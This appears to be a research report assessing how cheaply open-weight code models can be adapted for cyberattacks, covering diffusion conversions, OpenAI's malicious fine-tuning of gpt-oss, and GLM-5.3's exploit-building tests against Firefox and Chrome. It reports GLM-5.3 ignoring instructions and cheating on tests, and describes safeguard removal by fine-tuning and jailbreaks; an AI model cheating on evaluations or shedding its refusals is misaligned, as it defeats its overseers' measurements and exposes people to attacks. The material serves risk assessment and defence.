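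Even the small lead may depend on how the researchers sampled Dream's programs. Dream solved hardly more problems with ten attempts than with one, which suggests that its attempts were nearly identical. *Exploring the Potential of Diffusion Large Language Models in Code Generation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested several diffusion models at different settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are. At a high temperature, Dream solved 66.3% of HumanEval problems within five attempts, more than the converted model did with ten, but its success rate on each attempt fell to 38.6%.

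A weak model can also have a high pass@10. In one of Peng and colleagues' trials, aligning only the upper third of the layers gave almost the same pass@10 as aligning all of them (31.7% against 31.0%), but half the pass@1 (9.0% against 18.0%). That difference would matter to an attacker who has no tests to pick out the working program.

The comparison also leaves out the stronger diffusion models that specialise in code. In tests by Li and colleagues, Dream-Coder solved 76.2% of HumanEval problems with one attempt at each, and DiffuCoder solved 69.5%. Both models have 7 billion parameters and downloadable weights. Mercury-Coder-Small, a commercial diffusion model, solved 85.4%. The best autoregressive model they tested, Seed-Coder-8B, solved 86.5%, and its weights are also free to download.

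The 4B model is more than six times as large as Peng and colleagues' converted 0.6B model, but it did slightly worse on MBPP with one attempt per problem, where the smaller model solved 15.7%. With ten attempts, both solved 37.0%. One possible cause is the limit of 128 tokens on each answer, which might cut off longer programs. When Li and colleagues raised Dream-Coder's limit from 128 to 256 tokens, its MBPP score rose from 40.0% to 59.6%. But DiffuCoder's score hardly changed, so the limit may not be the whole explanation.

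"Competitive" is therefore a fair description for one benchmark family and one way of counting, but it does not mean that converting a model for a few thousand dollars produces one of the better open code models, or even one of the better open diffusion models.

### Whether conversion adds coding ability

The more important comparison for misuse is with the original Qwen3 models, which an attacker could run unchanged. The Qwen Team tested its pretrained models on the same four benchmarks and published the average. Averaging Peng and colleagues' one-attempt scores in the same way gives a rough before and after:

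| Model | Original, average score | Converted, average score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 36.2% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 63.5% | 23.0% |

The converted 0.6B model scores half as high as its original, and the converted 4B model scores little more than a third as high as its original. Bertolani and colleagues separately tested the original Qwen3-4B on HumanEval, where it solved 72.0% of the problems with one attempt at each, more than the converted version solves with ten.

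These comparisons are inexact because the groups used different prompts and sampling settings, which can change scores substantially. For example, Bertolani and colleagues measured 63.4% on HumanEval for Qwen3-8B, while Li and colleagues measured 85.1%, a difference of about 22 points. Peng and colleagues also describe their starting points only as pretrained checkpoints, which may not be the versions the others tested. But the gap between the original and converted 4B models on HumanEval is more than 41 points, so differences in testing probably explain some but not all of it.

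The available evidence suggests that this conversion removes coding ability. Peng and colleagues could have tested this directly by running the original models under their own settings. An even more informative control would be to train the autoregressive original on the same coding data for the same number of steps, without converting it. If that model outperformed the converted one, an attacker with $5,200 to spend would do better to fine-tune the original than to convert it.

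*Assessing Small Language Models for Code Generation* (2025) reports that Phi-1, an older autoregressive model with 1.3 billion parameters, scores 52% on HumanEval with one attempt and 61% with ten. The converted 4B model matches Phi-1's ten-attempt score but falls far short of its one-attempt score, despite having three times as many parameters.

A converted model could still be useful if it solved problems that other models could not. Li and colleagues looked for this by comparing three diffusion models with three autoregressive ones on the pooled problems from three benchmarks. Both groups solved 367 of the problems, only the autoregressive group solved another 149, and only the diffusion group solved another 105. Those 105 problems are a sizeable number, but any two groups of models would probably differ somewhat, and the diffusion group included the commercial Mercury model. The test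 does not show whether a diffusion model solves problems that the model it was converted from misses.

### Cheaper and dearer ways to adapt a model

Bertolani and colleagues list the training data of several other diffusion models, so the same assumptions give a rough price for training each one. The costs in the table are based on the usual 6 FLOP per parameter per token, except for Peng and colleagues' model, whose cost includes the frozen teacher's compute. The HumanEval scores are for one attempt per problem. Bertolani and colleagues chose the best settings they found for each of the other three models, which favours those models somewhat.

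| Model | Starting point | Training tokens | Estimated cost | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B | Nothing (trained from scratch) | 2.3 trillion | $230,000 | 33.5% |
| Dream 7B | Autoregressive | 580 billion | $51,000 | 57.9% |
| Peng and colleagues' 4B model | Autoregressive | Up to 79 billion | $5,200 | 30.5% |
| SDLM 3B | Autoregressive | 2.3 billion | $90 | 63.4% |

SDLM was the cheapest conversion and produced the best code. It is a hybrid that generates text from left to right but fills in several upcoming tokens at a time, so it departs much less from its parent model's method than a pure diffusion model does. This may explain both the low cost and the good score, though the models also differ in their parents and their data.

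Li and colleagues found similar results. They ran LLaDA with block diffusion, which becomes more like autoregressive generation as the blocks get shorter. On LiveCodeBench, a set of recent competition problems, LLaDA solved 7.9% of the problems with one-token blocks and 1.5% with a single 512-token block. On HumanEval, it did best with 16-token blocks.

SDLM matters more than alignment in deciding whether to withhold methods. If a conversion like SDLM's, at about $90, keeps most of a model's coding ability, an attacker who wants a diffusion model doesn't need alignment, which cuts the cost of a conversion from $6,600 to $2,200. Withholding alignment would protect little, because other researchers have already published cheaper methods.

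Instead of converting a model, a developer can take a finished model of either kind and post-train it on code. In Li and colleagues' tests, Dream-Coder, the Dream family's code model, scores 19.5 points higher on HumanEval than Dream. Li and colleagues caution that this comparison does not isolate the effect of the code training, because the models differ in other ways too. DiffuCoder's developers used only 21,000 coding examples for its reinforcement learning.

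Ahmadi, Parthasarathi and Cui (2026) used even less data in *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL*. They post-trained LLaDA-8B on 14,632 coding problems, rewarding it when its programs passed the tests. They trained only a small set of added weights (a technique called LoRA), which takes much less memory than updating the whole model. The resulting model scored higher than the original on both HumanEval and MBPP, at answer limits of 256 and 512 tokens.

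Ahmadi and colleagues argue that ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces whichever ways of filling in the text the model happens to try first. The trained model succeeds more often on its first attempt, but its answers become so similar that further attempts help less. Their method keeps the spread of the trained model's answers close to that of the original model. This variety makes repeated attempts more useful to an attacker who can test programs automatically.

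Adapting autoregressive models now takes less compute as well. For its smaller models, the Qwen Team used distillation, in which a small model learns to match the probabilities that a larger one assigns to each possible next token. This took about a tenth of the GPU time of the team's full four-stage post-training and gave better results, both with one attempt per problem and with 64. Someone who downloads a small Qwen3 model benefits from this saving without knowing the method, and a restriction on conversion methods would not change that.

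None of these results shows that a cheap conversion can handle large programming jobs. Li and colleagues tested six open-weight diffusion models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs to fix in existing software projects, and none of the models solved any of the problems. The test was hard for them because they lacked the tools that let a coding agent search files, run programs and revise its work. The result suggests that these models are a poor starting point for attacks that require work across a large body of code, but they could still be harmful because malicious code can be short.

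### Whether faster generation makes working code cheaper

Speed is the main practical argument for diffusion models. A converted model that wrote working code faster than its parent could be worth using even if it solved somewhat fewer problems. This depends largely on how many passes the model makes, because fewer passes save time but lower the quality of the code.

Li and colleagues timed five open-weight diffusion models on HumanEval and compared them with CodeLlama-7B, an autoregressive model from 2023. The table gives their results for DiffuCoder. Dividing the time per problem by the share of problems solved gives the processing time per solved problem. The last column gives the computation per solved problem, calculated the same way.

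| Model and setting | Solved, one attempt | Time per problem | Time per problem solved | Compute per problem solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffuCoder, 256 passes | 62.2% | 19.9 s | 32 s | 4.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP |
| DiffuCoder, 64 passes | 41.5% | 5.0 s | 12 s | 1.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP |
| DiffuCoder, 32 passes | 38.4% | 2.5 s | 6.5 s | 9.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP |
| DiffuCoder, 8 passes | 28.7% | 0.6 s | 2.1 s | 3.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP |
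| CodeLlama, with cache | 41.5% | 4.0 s | 9.6 s | 1.8 × 10¹³ FLOP |

At the setting where DiffuCoder solves the most problems, it takes more than three times as long as CodeLlama for each success. With 32 passes or fewer, it takes less time than CodeLlama but solves fewer problems. The problems it fails to solve tend to be the harder ones, and its speed does not make up for those failures.

The time saved also varies greatly between models. With eight passes, Dream-Coder took about 5.7 seconds per problem solved, but the general-purpose Dream took about 50 because it solved only 1.2% of the problems. CodeLlama is also a weak baseline. An autoregressive model that ran at CodeLlama's speed but solved 85% of the problems, as Qwen3-8B did in Li and colleagues' main tests, would need about 4.7 seconds per problem solved. DiffuCoder can still take less time than that with 16 passes or fewer, but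 it then leaves two-thirds of the problems unsolved.

DiffuCoder compares less favourably on computation than on time. Even with eight passes, it used about 18 times as much computation per success as CodeLlama. It can still finish sooner because an autoregressive model that answers one request at a time leaves much of a GPU idle. Someone who wants code in bulk, which is the case that matters most for misuse at scale, can fill that idle capacity by running many requests together. The diffusion model's time advantage would then probably shrink or disappear.

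Hybrid models are more likely to save computation. In Bertolani and colleagues' mathematics test, SDLM used about a third less computation than Qwen3-4B, a slightly larger autoregressive model, but solved only 62% of the problems, compared with 81% for Qwen3-4B. The two used nearly the same amount of computation per correct answer. There is no equivalent measurement for code, but SDLM's accuracy was closer to Qwen3-4B's there (63.4% against 72.0% on HumanEval), so a modest saving is possible.

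Mercury-Coder-Small has the strongest claim of any diffusion model to being both capable and fast, and it nearly matched the best autoregressive models on HumanEval. Li and colleagues did not measure its speed. Its developer, Inception Labs, offers it only as a hosted service and has not disclosed its size or training data, so outsiders cannot work out what it costs to run. They also cannot copy it by applying a published conversion method.

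## Capability tests: what further training adds to cyberattack ability

Most of the conversions discussed so far left a model worse at coding than the original. Developers add skill with other kinds of further training, such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so these matter more for misuse. The two best-documented cases had different results. In 2025, OpenAI tried to make its open-weight model as dangerous as it could, but barely improved the model's cybersecurity ability. A year later, the Chinese company Z.ai reported that post-training alone had more than doubled a model's score on a test of building attacks.

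### OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released its two open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls this approach malicious fine-tuning. It assumes an attacker who understands machine learning, can collect specialised data and can spend millions of dollars on computing, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, the researchers further trained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, with the reinforcement learning software that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models.

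Part of the training taught the model to stop refusing harmful requests. The rest gave it practice in biology or cybersecurity. In biology, it learned to answer specialist questions using a web browser. In cybersecurity, it practised on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which a competitor breaks into a deliberately flawed system to recover hidden text. The researchers kept the professional-level challenges for the final test. They also tested the model on five cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an attacker must carry out several steps in sequence.

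The practice hardly helped with hacking. Scores on the professional challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and every version of gpt-oss scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model. No model succeeded on the cyber ranges without hints. Wallace and colleagues also trained gpt-oss on successful solutions from a stronger model, and separately had it choose among several next steps. Neither method added more than four percentage points.

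Biology scores rose much more. On one set of questions, the original gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained model beat the human expert baseline. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the end of refusals and to the browser. Neither helped with hacking, because the original model had never refused the hacking tasks and browsing turned up useful information only 4% of the time. Most of the model's failures had little to do with security. It wasted time on slow commands, mishandled its tools, or gave up on promising approaches too early.

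OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the retrained model did not reach "High" capability in either field, according to *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). OpenAI uses that label for abilities that would significantly increase existing risks of severe harm.

A developer is well placed to run such a test, because few attackers have its training software or staff. If OpenAI could not make gpt-oss much better at hacking, a criminal group with the same model would probably have struggled too. But OpenAI was testing its own product before a release, and Wallace and colleagues say they may have missed the model's full ability because their training data included no real, previously unknown flaws, their tools were basic, and the hacking scores had wide margins of error.

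The comparison with other models is also weaker for cybersecurity. In biology, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models, although they underestimated those models by not retraining them. In cybersecurity, they compared it only with o3. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that fine-tuning added little to gpt-oss's hacking ability, but much weaker evidence that gpt-oss added little to what attackers could already download. Wallace and colleagues also warn against relying on marginal risk alone, because small additions can accumulate over a series of releases.

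The scores are out of date because much stronger models have replaced both gpt-oss and o3. The explanation for the failure is less dated. The model lacked the general ability to complete long tasks, and training on 264 security puzzles did not give it that ability.

Wallace and colleagues described their training method only at a high level, judging that the benefits of transparency outweighed any help to attackers. They did not release the retrained weights. Researchers can therefore take a middle course between publishing a full recipe and publishing nothing.

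### GLM-5.3: more post-training on the same base

Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 in August 2026, after a short delay for safety testing. In its model card, *GLM-5.3*, the company states that the model has the same base as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and that "every gain comes from post-training". This is close to a natural experiment, because the two models share their pretraining. Z.ai reported these scores:

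| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Best other model listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding known flaws) | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench (progress towards a working attack) | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym (tasks solved in six hours, out of 869) | 39 | 130 | 293 |
| DeepSWE (ordinary software engineering) | 46.2% | 66.9% | 72.7% |
| Terminal Bench 3.0 (long command-line tasks) | 4.6% | 28.3% | 34.6% |

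The largest gains in cybersecurity came on the harder step of turning a flaw into an attack. ExploitBench tests this step on flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley of Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd built the benchmark, according to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* explains that the benchmark scores progress through five tiers, the last being the ability to run any command on the target.

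The 54.4% is therefore an average of how far GLM-5.3 got, not the share of attacks it finished. A model that got about halfway on every flaw would score roughly the same as one that finished half the attacks and made no progress on the rest. Z.ai also pooled what the model achieved over three revisions of each task, which can only raise the score.

The CyberGym gain looks small partly because GLM-5.2 was already closer to the maximum score. The share of failed tasks fell by about a third, from 22.8% to 15.5%. But success on CyberGym falls far short of creating a new attack. noze's *GLM-5.3* notes that the benchmark's original paper reported 759 crashes in tested software, of which manual review confirmed only nine as previously unknown vulnerabilities.

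The model card describes in detail how Z.ai tested GLM-5.3, but it does not give the conditions behind GLM-5.2's security scores. If the older model had worse tools or less time, some of GLM-5.3's apparent gain came from the set-up. In *Harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap*, Iozzo found that a good harness, the software that gives a model its tools and organises its work, closed most of the gap between open-weight models and Anthropic's Opus. Iozzo also compared GLM-5 and GLM-5.1, two earlier models in the series that share a base. GLM-5.1 matched Opus across the board, and Iozzo concluded that post-training mattered more than architecture.

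**Post-training cost.** The model card gives no figure for the compute, money or staff time used in the post-training. Z.ai describes the post-training as scaled up, so it was probably not cheap. The company has far more money than most attackers. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, noted in its report on GLM-5.2 that Z.ai was worth $7 billion when it went public in January 2026.

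The base model was a large investment too. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report for the first model in the series, describes base training that began with 27 trillion tokens, about 340 times as many as Peng and colleagues used for a conversion. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, compared with 4 billion in their largest model. Z.ai's result shows how much further training can add to a strong base model, but it doesn't show that a small group could afford to do the same.

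**Post-training on cyber tasks.** Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai specifically trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by having it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. Z.ai calls the model's cyber capability "emergent", although that word suggests a by-product. The company also says the capability developed faster than it expected, and the size of the jump may have surprised it even though it trained for the skill.

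GLM-5.3 also improved greatly at ordinary programming, especially on long tasks. This fits what Wallace and colleagues saw in gpt-oss, which failed because it lacked general persistence and skill with tools. If the same training makes a model better at both repairing and attacking software, restricting the methods that help attackers would also restrict methods that most programmers want. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 on both kinds of task, so the published scores cannot separate the effects of each.

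### Outside tests of GLM-5.3

Several outside groups have tested GLM-5.3 and found it highly capable of cyberattacks for an open-weight model. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which reports tests that Anthropic published on 29 September 2026, concludes that the model can build complete attacks on its own. The paper compares it with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered only to selected organisations because of this ability. It also cites a 17 September assessment by CAISI that rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

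Anthropic competes with Z.ai. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to Anthropic's restrictions on access to Mythos, arguing that small security teams and open-source developers need advanced tools too. Anthropic therefore has an interest in showing that a free rival is dangerous. It has less interest in announcing that the rival nearly matches its own product, so the finding about capability is somewhat easier to trust than the finding about poor safeguards. CAISI's assessment also supports the capability finding.

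An evaluation that Japan's AI Safety Institute published on 30 October checks the jump from GLM-5.2 more directly. It found GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Z.ai's ExploitBench scores show a similar ratio. Z.ai also does not seem to have understated the score of at least one competitor, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3. CAISI measured 32% for it on ExploitBench, and Z.ai's table lists 32.2%.

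Irregular, an AI security company, tested GLM-5.3 on longer attacks. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. Like pass@k, this count gives full credit for a single success, so it shows little about how reliably the model could repeat one. GLM-5.3 still trails the best closed models, by six to seven months according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

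In separate tests, Irregular found that the model repeatedly ignored instructions. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, describes some of this behaviour as cheating, which could inflate benchmark scores if testers miss it. As precautions on CyberGym, Z.ai removed the software's version histories from the test environment and limited the model to a short list of websites.

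### Working attacks on Firefox, and none on Chrome

Benchmarks mostly use old flaws, but in October 2026 the research group Epoch AI tried GLM-5.3 on current versions of the Firefox browser. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) studied the patch gap, the time between a developer publishing the code of a security fix and users receiving it. An attacker who understands the fix may be able to work out the flaw.

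The researchers gave GLM-5.3 only what was public on the day each Firefox version came out. The model had a few simple tools and received no help after its first instruction (Cornelißen, 2026, *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits*). For all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, it produced a web page that could steal a file from the computer of anyone who opened it. It had up to 48 hours for each version, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours.

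Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in compute, but Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. That is at least $17,000 for each of the six versions. An attacker who didn't already have a set-up would have to pay for one even to make a single attack, but it is a one-time cost, so their average cost would fall towards $1,000 if they attacked every new release. A real attacker might need a simpler set-up, since the researchers also had to keep the experiment realistic and contained.

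The six successes were also not fully independent. Every attack on the most recent versions relied on the same undisclosed flaw, as well as the one that a published fix had revealed. Ament and colleagues reported the undisclosed flaw to Firefox's maker, Mozilla, which repaired it in its 27 October release. They expect the repair to make similar attacks harder, so the next one could cost considerably more than $1,000.

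They also spent about $100,000 trying to attack Google's Chrome browser in a similar way, and failed. They do not take this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better prompts or a stronger model might succeed. They named Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were due out in early November, as a possibly stronger model.

Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3, le modèle open-weight de Zhipu, égale presque Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic found a smaller version of the model, GLM-5.3 Flash, had built a reliable attack on Chrome for $20.40. This much cheaper result does not necessarily contradict the failure described above, because attacking an old version through a known flaw is far easier than finding a way into the current one. The price therefore means little unless the starting conditions are known.

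Ament and colleagues did all of this by paying for hosted access to GLM-5.3 as Z.ai had released it. They did not need to train a model, so a cheaper training method would not have saved them any money.

Avoiding hosted services altogether would take a lot of hardware. Even at one byte per parameter, the weights take up about 750 gigabytes, more than the combined memory of eight 80-gigabyte data-centre processors. The model's download page lists 37 quantized versions, which are compressed to run on less hardware, and only three fine-tuned ones. This is rough evidence of what people do with the model, but it suggests that for a model this large, more of them are working on reducing the hardware needed to run it than on training it further.

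### Whether refusals survive further training

Developers train models to refuse some harmful requests, but someone with the weights can train this behaviour away. Wallace and colleagues did this to gpt-oss, which then refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its scores on general benchmarks. They cite several earlier studies in which researchers fine-tuned other open-weight models to remove their safeguards.

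Attackers often do not have to train anything. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Le Fil IA reports that versions without the safeguards are already circulating online. Ament and colleagues met no refusals from Z.ai or any other provider when they asked the model to attack Firefox. They had presented the work as a security exercise, but it was otherwise no different from a real attack.

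Refusals are a particularly weak barrier in cybersecurity because defenders make many of the same requests as attackers. This probably helps explain why gpt-oss never refused the hacking tasks even before OpenAI retrained it, while it refused nearly all the questions in one of the biology tests.

Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. Only the trained behaviour is part of the downloaded weights, so an attacker who runs the model can leave out the screening and monitoring.

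Fasano and colleagues report that the techniques that worked on GLM-5.3 failed against Claude models with their safeguards in place. Other hosted models have done worse. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which get around refusals on many different requests, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But a company that hosts its model can fix such a weakness for every user at once, which Z.ai cannot do for downloaded copies of GLM-5.3.

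The effect of conversion on refusals is less clear. Peng and colleagues' method keeps the new model's hidden states close to the original's, which might preserve some of its refusals. But they enforced this similarity on coding material, where a model rarely has reason to refuse, and they measured only coding ability. They also started from pretrained checkpoints. Developers usually teach refusals during post-training, so even a conversion that preserved a checkpoint's behaviour perfectly may produce a code model with few safeguards.

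Researchers could settle much of this with a fairly simple experiment. They would convert a model that already refuses harmful coding requests, give both versions the same requests, and compare the answers. They would also need to check whether the converted model's answers worked, since a model that complies but writes broken malware is no more dangerous in practice.

Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, so that an attacker who removes the model's refusals gains less. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology material from gpt-oss's pretraining data and roughly halved several other biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues found no clear effect on biology scores when they compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model whose biology data had not been halved. This approach would be even harder in cybersecurity, because much of what an attacker needs is ordinary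 knowledge of how programs work.

### What tests without defenders leave out

In most of these tests, nobody was trying to stop the model. That is fairly realistic for building an attack on widely available software. Anyone can install Firefox, for example, and attack it on their own computer as often as they like without Mozilla knowing. But a test without defenders is not realistic for breaking into a company's network, where a failed attempt can raise an alarm.

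Wallace and colleagues' estimates show how much this can matter. They calculated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional challenges at least once. They thought a well-resourced attacker might manage that in a private test environment, but that so many attempts would probably deter anyone trying to stay unseen on a live system. Suppose each attempt had just a 1% chance of alerting the defenders, independently of the others. The chance of making 367 attempts unnoticed would be

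0.99³⁶⁷ ≈ 0.025, or 2.5%

Building the attack is also only one part of a campaign. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* notes that attackers must also find targets, deliver the attack and avoid detection, all of which take time and money. But it adds that building the attack has historically been the step most limited by scarce expertise. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos Preview built working attacks from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes. If models remove that bottleneck, the other steps will limit attackers more than they used to. The tests of GLM-5.3 on Firefox did not measure those other steps.

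Longer simulations capture some of these steps. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on narrow security tasks, but only as well as the older Opus 4.5 on longer cyber ranges. Short tasks alone would therefore have made the open-weight model look closer to the leading models than it was. Irregular's results for GLM-5.3 also suggest that long attacks remain difficult, even in a controlled simulation.

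Tests that leave out defenders don't measure how much the same models help them. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face, which hosts many open-weight models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Fasano and colleagues also expect GLM-5.3 to be useful to defenders, though they criticize its safeguards. The Firefox experiment led to the repair of a serious flaw. Ament and colleagues recommend that developers keep fixes private until they are ready to ship and then deliver them faster, which would give attackers less time whichever model they used.

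Some of the omissions make the tests overstate the danger, but another may make them understate it. GLM-5.3 worked alone on Firefox, while a skilled attacker could correct its mistakes and take over the steps it handles badly. An attacker working with the model might have succeeded on Chrome or spent less on Firefox. Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether attackers or defenders will gain more from open-weight models. Testing that would require a security team with its own copy of the model, working against the attackers during the experiment.

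## Compute and market data: who can build capable code models

Very few organisations could have built the model that Ament and colleagues used against Firefox, but many can afford to run it. The barrier that compute poses therefore depends on what someone wants to do with a code model.

### What has changed since PolyCoder

In 2022, Frank Xu, Uri Alon, Graham Neubig and Vincent Hellendoorn of Carnegie Mellon University released PolyCoder, a code model with 2.7 billion parameters. They trained it on 249 gigabytes of code in 12 programming languages. They told VentureBeat that this was the biggest model their laboratory's server could train, and that a bigger one would need a cluster of servers. They thought "nearly no one" outside well-resourced companies could train a model near the size of Codex or AlphaCode, a similar system from DeepMind.

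Many university laboratories can now afford to train a model at Codex's scale. At the H100 speed and rental price assumed earlier, turning GPT-3 into Codex would cost about $21,000 today, and training the original GPT-3 model would cost about the same. Even if the true figures were several times higher, a research grant could cover them.

Pretraining a good small model has not become cheap, however. VentureBeat cites a 2020 estimate by AI21 Labs that a language model with 1.5 billion parameters cost between $80,000 and $1.6 million to train. The earlier estimate of $770,000 for pretraining the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model falls within that range. Computing costs much less than it did in 2020, but developers now train even small models on trillions of tokens.

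The larger change is that small groups no longer have to pretrain a model themselves. PolyCoder's developers complained that large companies were holding back research by keeping their code models private, and hoped their own release would persuade others to publish. Companies have since released the weights of far larger and better models, so a laboratory with one server can now start from one it could not have trained itself.

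### Four groups and what each must pay

Today's developers and users fall into four groups with very different costs.

| Group | Rough cost of compute | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Can pretrain a leading model | Billions of dollars a year | Anthropic |
| Can post-train a large open-weight model | Hundreds of thousands to many millions of dollars | Z.ai |
| Can adapt a small model | About ten dollars to several thousand | Kuiper and Bagheri |
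| Can only run a model | From about a dollar for a long task | Anyone with a hosted account |

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. That money also pays for serving customers and running experiments, so it is not the cost of one model. Owning the hardware takes even more capital. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre at about $38 billion to build and equip, plus $0.9 billion a year to operate.

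Chinese developers get close to the leaders with much less compute. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, recently cancelled a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) gives a rental price of $7.19 an hour for the B300, a chip of that generation. At that price, $150 million would rent about 2,400 of them for a year, while Anthropic spends that much on compute in about a day and a half.

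The memory needed to post-train a model as large as GLM-5.3 gives a rough minimum cost. Updating every weight by the usual method takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or about 12 terabytes for a model with 753 billion parameters. A B300 holds 288 gigabytes, so this takes at least 42 chips. A cluster of 64 would cost about $330,000 a month, not counting staff, data and failed runs. Reinforcement learning needs more computing power because the model must also generate huge numbers of practice attempts. Training only a small set of added weights would take fewer chips. A well-funded start-up or a criminal group with several million dollars could pay for a modest run, but it would also need engineers who can keep such a cluster working.

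Adapting a small model costs from $11 for Kuiper and Bagheri's conversions to an estimated $5,200 for Peng and colleagues' largest. The B300's higher price doesn't change these estimates much, because the chip is more than twice as fast as an H100. At these prices, compute hardly restricts anyone with the skill to do the work.

The price of running a model varies widely. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares the costs of attacking simulated networks. A run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with either Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, both closed models from Anthropic. With two Chinese open-weight models, it cost an estimated $46 (GLM-5.2) and $1.19 (DeepSeek V4-Pro). These figures use the developers' advertised prices. AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so its real costs may have differed.

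A cheap run may also achieve less, and V4-Pro did not get as far into the networks as Opus 4.5. AISI therefore also compared prices on tasks that both models in a pair always solved. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost $0.28, about 45 times less.

Some people can run a model on their own computer instead of paying a provider. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models small enough for a consumer graphics card lagged the leading models by a year or less. That finding comes from tests of general knowledge, reasoning and user preference, so it may not hold for long cyberattacks. But someone who only needs a model to write short programs may already own the hardware to run it.

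### The price of using models

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. They used five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill, and looked for the cheapest way to reach each score at different dates. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, gives the same trend as a fall of about 47% per quarter since 2023. Over four quarters, that leaves

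0.53⁴ ≈ 0.08, or about one-thirteenth of the original price

The figure measures what people pay to use models, not what developers pay to train them, and the two can move in opposite directions. Developers often train a small model for much longer than would make the best use of their training compute. This makes training more expensive, but the small model is cheaper to run. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, recent open-weight models used about 20 times as much data per parameter as a well-known 2022 rule recommended.

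Other measurements show slower falls. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given benchmark score falls 5-fold to 10-fold a year. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models and found that the quality-adjusted price fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half. The price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models write enough extra tokens to cancel out the lower price per token.

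These results are compatible because Roodman and Bye track the price of the cheapest model that can reach a fixed score, while Zhu tracks prices across the market, where many buyers stay with expensive models or move to harder work. An attacker who repeats the same simple task and switches to the cheapest adequate model could see costs fall at roughly Roodman and Bye's rate, while one who always wants the best model might save nothing. Neither rate is specific to misuse, and Roodman and Bye's benchmarks include no coding or hacking tests.

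### The cost of training to a given level

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho's personal best guess is that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about tenfold a year. Ho gives an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. The estimate covers both pretraining and post-training, but the evidence for post-training is especially thin because few developers say how much compute they use for it.

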